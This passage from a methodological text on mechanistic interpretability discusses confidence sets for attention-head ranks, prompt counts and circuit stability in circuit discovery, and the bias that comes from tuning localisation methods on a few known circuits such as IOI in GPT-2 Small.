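| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 5 | 4 to 5 |

The set of ranks for Trenton comes from comparing it with each of the other four areas. Linton is clearly higher and Albany clearly lower, which rules out ranks 1 and 5. The differences from Gordon and Jordan could be due to chance, so Trenton could hold any rank from 2 to 4.

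The same procedure works for attention heads. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, provide software for it and describe the steps:

1. Calculate each head's average score and the covariances between these averages. Two heads' averages have a positive covariance if they tend to score high on the same prompts.
2. For the head of interest j and every other head k, calculate the standard error of the difference between their averages. Its square is the variance of j plus the variance of k minus twice their covariance.
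3. Simulate random errors with these covariances many times. Each time, divide the simulated difference between j and each other head by its standard error, and record the largest absolute value. Let c be the value that 95% of these maxima stay below.
4. Treat a difference as clear if it is more than c standard errors from zero.
5. The lower end of the set is the number of heads clearly above j, plus 1. The upper end is the total number of heads minus the number clearly below j.

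Suppose a head ranks 5th of 144, with 3 heads clearly above it, 110 clearly below it and 30 that can't be clearly placed on either side. The 95% set for its rank therefore runs from 4 to 34. The best single estimate is 5th, but the data are not enough to conclude that the head belongs in the top 10, or even the top 30.

Step 2 matters because all heads receive the same prompts. Suppose the scores of two heads each have a standard deviation of 0.2 across 50 prompts. If the scores are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference is 0.04. If their correlation is 0.8, because both heads score high on the same prompts, the standard error is only 0.018. Error bars for each head don't account for this correlation, so they can make two heads look indistinguishable when a direct comparison would separate them.

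This set is valid for a head chosen in advance. If the researcher picks a head because it ranks highly, the procedure should cover all heads at once, so step 3 should take the largest difference over every pair. A related procedure lists every head that could plausibly belong to the top τ. In the example above, four of the five areas could be among the top two. For a circuit, this list shows which heads a cut-off excluded only because of noise.

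A simpler method is to resample the prompts many times, rank the heads each time and report the middle 95% of each head's ranks. Mogstad and colleagues show that this fails when scores are equal or nearly equal. If 100 heads have no effect, they are tied, and under the paper's definition they all share the best of the 100 places. Resampling scatters each head across those places, and cutting off the extremes tends to remove the shared rank. This is a risk for circuits because heads with almost no effect are common.

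Intervals also tend to widen as the pool grows. Mogstad and colleagues found narrow intervals for the ranks of the 50 most populous commuting zones (areas that share a labour market), but the rankings became much less informative when they included all zones or used smaller areas. Splitting heads into edges could also widen the intervals by adding comparisons and candidates with similar scores. Even a narrow interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts and does not show that the scoring method measures the right thing.

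### A head that moved from 27th to 12th

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show both how useful ranks can be and how easily they can exaggerate a result. They studied attribution patching, which applies EAP's gradient estimate to whole components instead of edges. They found that most of the error in this linear estimate comes from nonlinear responses later in the network, and they correct for it with a second-order term:

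corrected estimate = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component's output, g is the gradient of the metric and H is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives. The first term is ordinary attribution patching. The second accounts for how the gradient changes as the output changes, and takes one more backward pass to compute.

The main example is head L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4, counting from zero) in GPT-2 Small, which belongs to the IOI circuit. On 50 prompts, activation patching gave it an effect of 0.765 and ranked it 7th of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. It recovered 15 of the 20 lost places but only 39% of the missing effect, so the ranks make the correction look more complete than it was.

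The correction also improved the overlap with activation patching's top heads:

| Heads kept | In common, attribution patching | In common, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 (80%) | 9 (90%) |
| 15 | 14 (93%) | 15 (100%) |
| 20 | 19 (95%) | 20 (100%) |
| 26 | 25 (96%) | 26 (100%) |

In the main text, Zhang and Wang highlight the rise from 95% to 100% at 20 heads, which is a difference of one head, L4H11. The gains at 15 and 26 come from the same head, so the three gains are not separate pieces of evidence. They credit L4H11 with the improvement at every cut-off, but it cannot explain the gain at 10 because it still ranks 12th after the correction.

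The size of the gain also depends on where the list ends. Attribution patching ranked L4H11 27th, so a list of 27 heads instead of 26 would have included all of activation patching's top 26. Zhang and Wang based the cut-off on the known size of the circuit, but that size is unknown for a new behaviour and uncertain even for IOI. The paper treats 20 heads as the standard boundary, but one of its figures marks 23 known circuit heads and its longest list has 26.

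This comparison uses activation patching as its reference, not a planted circuit. That is a fair test of the correction because attribution patching is meant to approximate activation patching. But 100% overlap means only that the two methods selected the same heads, including any that activation patching selected wrongly.

The correction fixed an important error near the cut-off but didn't improve the ranking as a whole. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after. This is consistent with the improvement for L4H11, because moving one head 15 places changes the order of only 15 of the 10,296 pairs, which changes τ by at most 0.003.

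Results on other tasks were mixed. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, applying the correction in five steps raised the top-5 overlap from 70.1% to 83.2%, a gain of about two-thirds of a head. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the single-step correction raised the average error on the five most important components from 22% to 47%, because the change in activations was too large for a second-order estimate. The five-step version reduced the error to 18%.

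The overlap also depends on how the paper combines prompts. A separate table gives attribution patching a top-10 overlap of 93.2% for IOI in GPT-2 Small, compared with 80% in the table above. The overlap for a single list of ten heads is always a multiple of 10%, so 93.2% must be an average over several rankings, probably one per prompt. Averaging scores before ranking the heads measures something different from ranking them on each prompt and then averaging the overlap.

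Zhang and Wang give confidence intervals for many of their error estimates but not for the rankings. The fourfold underestimate for L4H11 is unlikely to be just noise, because it is large and both methods used the same prompts. It is less certain that the two methods would again put the head on opposite sides of the cut-off with 50 new prompts.

### What to report with a rank

Researchers who report a rank should give readers enough information to work out how surprising it is. They should describe the pool and its size, the number of true items, and any filtering or sampling. They should also give the rule for ties, the scores of the head and its neighbours, and an interval. If they tried several scoring rules, they should say how many, because the best of several rankings will tend to look good by chance.

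With invented figures, "the method ranked a true head 5th of 144" might become:

- **Pool:** all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, without MLP layers, filtering or sampling. The reference circuit contains 26 of them.
- **Result:** the head, named in advance, ranked 5th with an average effect of 0.30. The heads in 4th and 6th place scored 0.31 and 0.29, and there were no ties.
- **Uncertainty:** the 95% set for the rank was 4 to 34, based on 50 prompts.
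- **Baseline:** ranking heads by the size of their activation change put the same head 9th.

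## How many prompts a localisation result needs

In the last section's example, a head that ranked 5th on 50 prompts could have belonged anywhere from 4th to 34th. More prompts would narrow that range. Studies differ widely in how many they use. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang used 50, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used 200, and Hanna and colleagues used 1,000. The number needed depends on how much scores vary between prompts and how close the competing scores are. The prompts also have to cover the kinds of input the claim is about, which can't be achieved by adding more prompts of the same kind.

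### The standard error of an importance score

If an edge's effects on n independent prompts have a standard deviation of σ, its average score has a standard error of σ/√n. This is the typical distance between the average and the value that unlimited prompts would give. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

Suppose two edges have true mean scores of 1.0 and 1.1, both with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, and a researcher scores them on separate sets of 100 prompts. The standard error of the difference is √(2/100), or 0.14, which is larger than the true difference of 0.1. The researcher will rank the edges in the wrong order 24% of the time. With 1,000 prompts each, the standard error falls to 0.045 and the ranking is wrong about 1% of the time.

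In practice, researchers score both edges on the same prompts, so the correlation between the edges' effects matters, as it did for the ranks of heads. If this correlation is ρ, the standard error of the difference is

σ √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

| Correlation between the two edges | Wrong order, 100 prompts | Wrong order, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6% | under 0.001% |
| 0 | 24% | 1.3% |
| −0.5 | 28% | 3.4% |

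When two edges are scored on the same prompts, a positive correlation between their scores makes the edges easier to compare. The correlation can be negative when each edge matters mostly for a different kind of sentence, and sharing prompts then makes the comparison harder.

A circuit depends on many such comparisons. Suppose ten edges just above the cut-off each have a mean score of 1.1, and ten just below it each have a mean score of 1.0. Taking one edge from each group gives 100 pairs. With uncorrelated scores and 1,000 prompts, an average of 1.3 of these pairs will be in the wrong order. The selected circuit will therefore often contain a wrong edge, even though each pair is nearly always in the right order.

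Whole components can be easier to separate than edges. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) selected 14 attention heads and four MLP layers in Llama-3-8B using 200 examples, and found nearly the same components using 1,000. This result supports using 200 examples for that task, but not for choosing among tens of thousands of edges.

### How much circuits change when the data change

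*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) is the most detailed study of this problem. It covers three tasks: IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement (SVA), in which the network must choose the verb form that matches a singular or plural noun. The models were GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B.

When the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small was measured on one prompt at a time, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to effects that already vary between prompts.

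The averages can be reliable despite this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10% of the mean with 100 prompts and about 3% with 1,000. That is accurate enough to identify an edge with a large effect, but may not be enough to determine which of two edges with similar effects belongs in the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to see how the noise affects whole circuits. They created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, then ran EAP-IG on each and compared every pair of resulting circuits. They did the same with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits and the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full network give different answers.

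| Task and model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Jaccard, paraphrases | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
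| SVA, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| SVA, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| SVA, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The overall averages were 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The paraphrase average leaves out SVA, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase its very simple prompts. On the five combinations that all three conditions share, the averages were 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80 respectively, so the bootstrap circuits were even less stable by comparison.

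Changing the method's settings could change the circuit almost completely. For IOI in Llama-Instruct, two variants of EAP produced circuits of six and nine edges with a Jaccard index of 0.071, which means they shared just one edge. On Greater-Than, changing how the scores were averaged and what replaced the ablated signals gave an index of 0.086. Those circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three. Because their sizes differed so much, the index could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

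Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small and obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80% of them.

### Is a Jaccard index of 0.8 a good minimum?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. In their results, only the circuit for SVA in GPT-2 Small met this criterion, and it consisted of a single edge under nearly every setting they tried.

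The threshold is much stricter for small circuits than for large ones. If two circuits have k edges each and share all but d of them, the index is (k − d)/(k + d). Two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge share six of eight distinct edges and score 0.75.

| Edges in each circuit | Index if one edge differs | Edges that can differ at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 2 |
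| 100 | 0.98 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 111 |

Many of the circuits in the study are small enough for one edge to matter this much. Large circuits, however, overlap by chance. For example, two random circuits that each contain half of a network's edges have an index of about 0.33. A paper should therefore report the sizes of its circuits and the number of edges that differ, as well as the index.

The bootstrap is also limited because its datasets share many prompts. Each contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times. If no edge had any real effect, circuits from two new datasets would overlap only by chance, but circuits from two bootstrap datasets would overlap more because both reflect the same accidental pattern in the original data.

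Méloux and colleagues found that bootstrap circuits were less similar to one another than circuits from new datasets were, and for IOI in Llama the circuit error was also much higher under the bootstrap. With equal numbers of prompts, one would expect bootstrap circuits to be at least as similar. The two conditions may have differed in something else, such as dataset size, so the gap between 0.56 and 0.79 is hard to interpret. For tasks like IOI, where a program generates the prompts, it is simpler to generate new datasets of the intended size.

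Using more bootstrap datasets measures the instability more precisely but doesn't reduce it. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found that 9.1% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 Small switched between positive and negative scores across ten samples, and they wanted to keep only edges with a consistent sign. To compute a confidence interval, they divide the standard deviation of an edge's score across bootstrap datasets by the square root of the number of datasets, so the interval narrows as datasets are added even though the score is just as unstable.

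But that standard deviation is already an estimate of the standard error. If an edge averages 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.05 across ten bootstrap datasets, the 95% interval is roughly −0.02 to 0.18, so the edge's sign is uncertain. Dividing the standard deviation by √10 shrinks the interval to between 0.05 and 0.11, and running more bootstraps would shrink it further without adding any prompts. The filter may still be useful for selecting edges, since it raised the average faithfulness across circuit sizes in all six validation comparisons, but its intervals are not 95% confidence intervals.

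### A more stable method, and the problem of mixed templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that part of the instability comes from how EAP-IG computes its scores. EAP-IG takes the average of the gradients g over K steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and multiplies it by the total change in the edge's signal a. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in the signal during that step:

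EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0) × (g_0 + … + g_{K−1})/K

CEAP score = g_0(a_1 − a_0) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

EAP-IG and CEAP give different scores when the signal changes by unequal amounts from step to step. Suppose the signal rises by 0.1, 0.1 and 1.8 in three steps, and the metric rises with it up to 0.2 and then stays flat. The gradients are 1, 1 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 2 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.33, because it gives the small early steps as much weight as the large last one. CEAP multiplies each rise by its own gradient and gets 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2, which is the true change in the metric. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, and that EAP-IG can rank them incorrectly.

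The tests of CEAP and EAP-IG covered IOI, SVA and Greater-Than in four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They compared the circuits found from four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn without repeats from about 10,000 per task, and kept sentence templates separate. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's, but not consistently more faithful.

Wu and colleagues kept the templates separate because they found that the model uses different circuits for different templates. For SVA in GPT-2 Small, they identified a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Méloux and colleagues reported high stability under paraphrasing, but they did not paraphrase SVA prompts, so the two results don't conflict.

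Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges can be interchangeable, so low overlap alone is weak evidence of different mechanisms. Wu and colleagues therefore also took the circuit from the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" and tested it on a second prompt, "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full network gave the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. That prompt's own circuit gave a difference of 0.07, but the circuit from the first prompt gave −0.22, favouring the wrong forms.

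This is only one pair, but there is a plausible reason for the failure. The verb has to agree with a noun near the beginning of the first prompt, but with the last word of the second. A network could reasonably handle these tasks differently, even though people may call both subject–verb agreement. Wu and colleagues go further and argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. They also tested the weight-sparse networks of Gao and colleagues, which still used different circuits for different templates.

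Averaging over mixed templates can hide such differences. If two templates are equally common, an edge with an effect of 2 in one and 0 in the other has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, just like the first edge in the opening example. More prompts will bring its average closer to 1, but its effect is not 1 on any prompt. Drawing exactly half of the prompts from each template removes the random variation in the mix, and reporting the two averages separately shows the edge's effect in each template.

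If the claim is meant to extend to new templates, the number of templates matters more than the number of prompts. Suppose that differences between templates account for 20% of the variance in an edge's effect, and a researcher uses 100 prompts from each of ten randomly chosen templates. The average effect is as precise as one from 48 prompts that each have their own template. Using 1,000 prompts per template raises that equivalent number to 50, while using ten prompts from each of 100 templates raises it to about 357.

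### Why a stable circuit can still be wrong

A method can be perfectly stable and still be wrong if it makes the same mistake every time. For example, plain EAP gives a score of zero to any edge whose signal lies where the metric is flat, on every dataset where this happens. Wu and colleagues note that a method could get a perfect Jaccard index by returning the same circuit for every task, so they also checked that CEAP's circuits were faithful.

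Méloux and colleagues found that, for subject-verb agreement (SVA) in Llama, circuits from new datasets had an average index of 0.80 but gave a different answer from the full network on 77% of prompts. Generating more data would lead to the same poor circuit.

Some methods use stability to select circuit components. *Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps a component only if it is selected often enough when random parts of the data are deleted, and leaves borderline cases undecided. *CIRCUS* (2026) scores edges by how many configurations of a method select them. On 20 prompts, this score had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of ablating the edge. Stable edges were somewhat more likely to matter, but stability was a poor substitute for measuring their effects.

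Instability doesn't prove that a circuit is wrong either. The network may have several circuits that work equally well, or two edges may have nearly equal effects and swap places at the cut-off. Stability measures whether another sample of prompts would give the same result. Testing whether that result is right still requires interventions or a known circuit.

### Failures that a good average hides

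A circuit can also behave quite differently from the network on some prompts even when the average is precise. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such prompts for the published IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than circuits. For each task, they made a million pairs from 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's and the circuit's outputs.

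| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI prompt was ordinary: "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The network predicted "Tiffany" and the circuit predicted "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the network outside the circuit, although four of those six pairs used the same sentence.

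For Docstring, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which has a parameter called "file", and the circuit wrongly predicted "file" each time. The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Its top answer matched the network's in all ten of its worst cases.

This was a harsher test than the circuits' original evaluations because the corrupted prompt could differ from the clean one in its objects and places as well as its names, which partly explains the high average divergence for IOI. The averages improved with the original pairing, but the worst IOI case was still more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The IOI dataset also has only eight objects, so even a million pairs can't test how the circuit handles any other object.

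Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, examined another kind of prompt that an evaluation can miss, those the network gets wrong. They compared the names each circuit chose on IOI with those GPT-2 Small chose. Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and agreed with 99.5% of the network's correct answers, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the network's errors. It gave the right name on the other 84.8%, so it performed the task better than the network it was supposed to explain. Three automatically found circuits reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

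Errors are rare, so they have little effect on the average. One of the test sets had 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, or 0.9%. At that rate, a circuit with these two agreement figures would match the network on about 98.8% of all prompts. A random sample of 100 prompts would contain about one error, too few to reveal the problem.

Part of the difference could be because errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, the gap shrank or disappeared in several multiple-choice settings but remained for every IOI circuit. They also restored the missing computation by adding 63 combinations of heads and positions to Wang and colleagues' circuit. This raised the share of errors it reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage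 points.

A bad score on an individual prompt can come from the metric rather than the circuit. Wu and colleagues found that extreme faithfulness scores, like the outliers for the IOI circuit mentioned earlier, usually come from dividing by a network effect close to zero, and they consider this variation largely harmless. This doesn't explain the failures above, because neither the divergence nor the agreement between answers is calculated by dividing by the network's effect. Both measures are therefore better than single-prompt faithfulness for finding failures.

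### Choosing the number of prompts

When the aim is to compare methods, using more prompts doesn't make up for having few known circuits.

1. List the kinds of input that the claim covers, such as sentence templates, name orders and objects. Use equal numbers of prompts from each template, and as many templates as possible if the claim should extend to new ones.
2. Run the method on about 100 prompts per template and save each edge's score on each prompt. If the templates give clearly different scores, analyse them separately.
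3. Take pairs of edges close to the cut-off and calculate s, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on the same prompt. Choose the smallest difference in means worth detecting, Δ. The number of prompts needed is then n = (z × s/Δ)², where z is 2.33 for a 1% chance of the wrong order. In the opening example this gives about 1,080 prompts with uncorrelated scores and 220 with a correlation of 0.8. Keeping the chance of any mistake among 100 pairs below 1% requires a z of 3.72, which raises the 220 to about 550.
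4. Generate at least five new datasets of this size and repeat the whole search on each. Report the circuit sizes, the number of edges that differ and how often each edge appears. If too many edges change, double the number of prompts. If doubling no longer helps, the remaining edges may be practically tied, and Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only those selected in most runs.
5. Test the final circuit on prompts that played no part in the search, and look at the worst cases as well as the average. If a type of failure affects a share q of prompts, the chance of missing it in n random prompts is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a failure that affects 1% of prompts, this is 37% with 100 prompts and 5% with 300.
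6. Collect rare but important cases deliberately. At an error rate of 0.9%, finding 100 of the network's errors takes about 11,500 prompts. Running the full network on that many is cheap, and the slower circuit tests can then use the 100 errors and a similar number of correct answers. Report the two groups separately, because an average over this mixture would not describe ordinary prompts.

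## Tuning a method on a few known circuits

If researchers choose a method's settings using the same circuits they report results on, the method will look better than it is, even if they use enough prompts. They may be tempted to do this when only a handful of known circuits are available.

### What researchers tune

Most localisation methods have at least six kinds of setting:

- the threshold, such as ACDC's τ or the penalty for keeping components (Conmy and colleagues ran Subnetwork Probing with 32 values of this penalty)
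- the size of the circuit, if the method returns a ranking
- the ablation
- the output metric
- the range of layers to search, and whether to include MLP layers
- the scoring rule, such as whether to rank edges by their signed scores or by absolute value

The options multiply. Five thresholds, three ablations, two metrics, two layer ranges and two scoring rules make 120 versions of one method.

### Twenty scoring rules and one circuit

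Suppose a researcher has one network with a single true head among 144, and tries 20 scoring rules that are unrelated to the task and to each other. Each rule puts the true head in the top five with probability 5/144, or 3.5%. The probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 5/144)²⁰ = 0.51

The true head's best rank across the 20 rules averages 7.4, compared with 72.5 for a single rule. If the paper describes only the winning rule, readers will compare its success with the 3.5% chance level and overrate it, because at least one of the 20 rules succeeds by chance half the time.

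Now suppose the researcher tests the winning rule once on a second network that also has one true head among 144. A useless rule has only a 3.5% chance of succeeding there.

| Procedure | Chance that a useless rule succeeds |
|---|---|
| One rule, one circuit | 3.5% |
| Best of 20 rules, one circuit | 51% |
| Best of 20 rules, then one test on a second circuit | 1.8% |
| Any of the 20 rules succeeds on both circuits | 2.4% |

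This protection is complete only the first time the second circuit is used. If the winning rule fails and the researcher keeps returning with new ones, the chance that at least one succeeds by luck is back to 51% after 20 attempts. The second test also has to be hard. If the second circuit had 15 true heads and success meant having at least one of them in the top five, a useless rule would pass 43% of the time.

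Real scoring rules are often variants of each other, which reduces the inflation. If the 20 rules behave like five unrelated ones, the chance of at least one success on the first circuit is 16%.

Tuning inflates average scores in the same way. Suppose ten settings are equally good, each with a true average AUROC of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10 from circuit to circuit. On five circuits, the best of the ten will average about 0.87 if their scores are uncorrelated, and 0.83 if the correlation is 0.8. With 50 circuits, these figures fall to 0.82 and 0.81.

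### Tuning that is easy to miss

Researchers can also tune a method to the reference circuit without an explicit search. A common way is to cut the ranking at the size of the reference circuit, as Zhang and Wang did for IOI. This is an oracle cut-off, because it uses information that a user of the method wouldn't have. Suppose the reference circuit has 26 heads, and a method places 9 of them in its top 10, 20 in its top 26 and 24 in its top 60 (invented figures).

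| Heads returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 26 (oracle) | 77% | 77% |
| 60 | 40% | 92% |

Precision at the true size is still a fair summary of the ranking. But someone studying a new behaviour might stop at 10 heads or at 60, and would get a very different circuit.

Choosing a threshold can also bring in information from the reference circuit. When Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC's Docstring circuit with the 37-edge reference, they showed the result for τ = 0.095, which has 34 edges. At τ = 0.005, ACDC returned 258 edges. Their illustrated IOI circuit used τ = 0.0575. Without a reference circuit, it would be hard to know which of these thresholds to use.

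The choice of ablation can hide tuning too. Switching ACDC from corrupted activations to zero ablation gives it perfect scores on the Tracr circuits but lowers its AUROC on IOI from 0.869 to 0.539. Reporting only the better ablation's score for each circuit would therefore overstate how well ACDC works for someone without a reference circuit.

A field can also tune its methods to one circuit, even if every researcher is careful. Researchers have tested ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and many later methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small. They tend to drop ideas that do badly there and publish ones that do well, so the surviving methods are partly selected for doing well on this circuit. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) warns that studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions".

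*IBCircuit* (2026) scored its method against the same IOI and Greater-Than references Conmy and colleagues used. The method beat the earlier methods on IOI but lost to ACDC on Greater-Than. The paper suggests Greater-Than is harder to learn because it has many correct answers. Tuning the method on IOI would produce the same pattern, and two circuits are too few to tell these explanations apart. Such tuning is less of a worry when a change has an independent justification, such as EAP-IG's correction for flat metrics, than when researchers kept the change only because it raised the score.

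### Separating calibration from evaluation

The simplest remedy is to fix the settings before looking at any results. In the studies that demonstrate *CircuitKIT*, Seth and colleagues use the logit difference, remove 30% of components and keep the same random seed unless they state otherwise. Fixed defaults can still be bad choices, but they aren't tuned to individual results.

If no sensible default exists, researchers can choose the setting by a fixed rule that doesn't use the answer. Makou and colleagues chose ACDC's threshold on their control condition and then applied it unchanged to all four word-frequency bands. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further so that smaller circuits produce a behaviour, replaces the oracle cut-off with a rule that takes the smallest circuit whose accuracy is within five percentage points of the full network's.

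Any rule like this needs separate prompts for choosing and for reporting. *Circuit Condensation* uses 2,000 training prompts to rank components, 2,000 validation prompts to choose the circuit, and 1,000 test prompts only once, after the choice. All 96 selected circuits were within five points of the original models' accuracy on the validation prompts, but only 91 were within five points on the test prompts. The test result is the better estimate because the validation prompts were used to choose the circuits.

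To support a claim about a method, researchers should hold out whole circuits, not just separate prompts, and keep related circuits on the same side of the split. For example, IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small belong together because a setting that happens to suit this network could help on both. *Circuit Condensation* uses similar reasoning in its statistical tests. It ran each of its 32 task-model combinations three times but counts 32 independent cases instead of 96, because the three runs share a model and data.

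InterpBench has enough networks to calibrate a method on some and evaluate it on the rest. With five circuits, a single split leaves too few for either calibration or evaluation.

### Leaving out one circuit at a time

Leave-one-circuit-out validation uses every circuit for both purposes, but never in the same round:

1. Set one circuit aside.
2. Try every setting on the remaining circuits and keep the one with the best average score.
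3. Run the method with that setting on the circuit set aside, and record the score.
4. Repeat for each circuit and average the recorded scores.

Researchers have to repeat step 2 in every round. If they choose the setting once, using all the circuits, and then go through the circuits one by one, every circuit has already influenced the choice.

Conmy and colleagues published enough results to try this on ACDC. The table gives its AUROC over edges for two metrics and two ablations. The Tracr networks don't output probabilities, so they have only one metric, and the table repeats their scores under both metrics.

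| Setting | Docstring | Greater-Than | IOI | Tracr, fraction of "x" | Tracr, reverse a list | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, corrupted activations | 0.982 | 0.853 | 0.869 | 0.679 | 0.200 | 0.717 |
| Task metric, corrupted activations | 0.972 | 0.461 | 0.589 | 0.679 | 0.200 | 0.580 |
| Divergence, zero ablation | 0.906 | 0.701 | 0.539 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.829 |
| Task metric, zero ablation | 0.929 | 0.491 | 0.447 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.773 |

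Choosing the best setting for each circuit gives an average of 0.941. Choosing the best single setting for all five circuits, the divergence with zero ablation, gives 0.829. Leave-one-circuit-out validation gives 0.669.

Most of the difference between the last two figures comes from one round. With list reversal set aside, the three language-model circuits outweigh the one remaining Tracr circuit, so corrupted activations have the best average, but they then score 0.200 on list reversal. Zero ablation has the best average in the other four rounds. With five circuits of two very different kinds, a single circuit can change which setting looks best, so the 0.669 is a rough estimate. Still, it indicates that nobody could have relied on these results to choose an ablation for a sixth circuit.

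The result is different if researchers decide in advance to use zero ablation for the Tracr circuits, because of how their references are defined, and corrupted activations for the rest. They then tune only the metric, and they choose the divergence in every round. The average is 0.941, the same as with the best setting for each circuit. The preference for the divergence over the task metric therefore holds up, even though Conmy and colleagues chose the metric and scored the methods on the same circuits. The ablation rule works only where a reference exists, so it doesn't help with a new behaviour.

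These calculations are possible because Conmy and colleagues reported the settings they tried, including those where ACDC scored poorly. Their two tables contain 96 AUROC values, covering three methods, two ablations, two metrics, and both edges and components.

Papers should also report the settings they tried for competing methods. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the five-step version of Zhang and Wang's correction had an average error of 18.0% on the five most important heads. Zhang and Wang highlight that it beat integrated gradients with 35 steps, which had an error of 18.5% and used 3.5 times as much compute. But integrated gradients with ten steps had an error of 17.3% and used the same compute as the correction. The difference between 17.3% and 18.0% could easily be chance, so it is fair to treat the two methods as tied.

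### How MIB divides its data

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, builds some of these safeguards into a public competition. For circuits, it covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from a dataset called ARC. The models are GPT-2 Small and three newer ones with up to 8 billion parameters. Each task has four sets of prompts:

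| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Colour questions | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC, challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

Researchers search for circuits on the training prompts and tune their settings on the validation prompts. Mueller and colleagues tuned a mask-training method this way, trying six values of its sparsity penalty. The public test set is for quick checks during development. For the final score, researchers upload their circuits or importance scores, which the benchmark evaluates on private prompts.

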